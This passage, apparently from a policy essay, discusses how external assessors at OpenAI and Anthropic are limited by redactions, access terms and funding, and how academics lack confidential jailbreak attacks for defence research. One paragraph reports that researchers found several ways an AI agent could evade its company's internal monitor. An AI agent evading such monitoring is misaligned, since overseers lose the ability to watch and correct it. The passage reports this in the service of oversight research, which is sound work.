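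OpenAI's assessors also face limits on how they can use what they hear. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see the material withheld from the public.

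These rights came after some resistance. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies had sought significant control over assessors' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

An early test suggests that redactions can remove much of the important evidence from an independent assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

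Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, because details of how a company does research are valuable to its rivals, whereas the earlier report dealt with the risk that AI agents inside the companies might misbehave. A report on jailbreaks might have less redacted for commercial reasons but more because the evidence is dangerous.

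Critics think OpenAI's programme is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

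OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The praise and the criticism came before the assessors had published results from the pilot.

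Payment is another possible threat to independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers make models safer, but Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

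None of the organisations named in these programmes is a university. Some of their staff do independent research like that of academic defenders, so the programmes admit a few dozen people at most, and everyone else can only read the reports. Most of the assessors study whether models misbehave on their own, not how outsiders jailbreak them, so an academic who builds filters against jailbreaks would learn little from these reports even if the companies removed nothing from them.

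METR's October report on OpenAI's internal monitoring is the closest the assessors have come to publishing a red-team finding. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways an AI agent could evade the system meant to monitor it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The case shows that a company can let outsiders publish an embarrassing weakness in its defences, at least when exploiting the weakness requires access to the company's own systems.

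### Which exclusion is documented

Academics cannot take part in the FMF's exchange, according to its announcement, and participants in the two weapons-related bounties cannot freely publish under the bounties' terms. But most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow disclosure, so the evidence does not support a general claim that academics must choose between reporting and publishing.

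The harm to defence research is an inference. Academics could plausibly build better filters if they could study the confidential attacks, but there are no published data on how many projects researchers abandoned or delayed for lack of them. Testimony about suspended accounts and restrictive terms concerns researchers' freedom to test models, so it does not establish how many projects were affected by lack of access to the attacks.

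The missing data would be fairly easy to collect. A survey could ask everyone who published a jailbreak defence in the past two years whether they had requested confidential attacks, who refused, and what they did instead. The organisers of the attack competition could report how many academics had asked them to test a defence, and how much worse each defence did on the confidential attacks than on the 95 public ones. The public attacks were chosen because they worked on no closed model, so they may be easier to block, and the comparison would need careful interpretation. Even so, a small difference would suggest that academics lose little by working with public attacks, at least for the kinds of attack in the competition.
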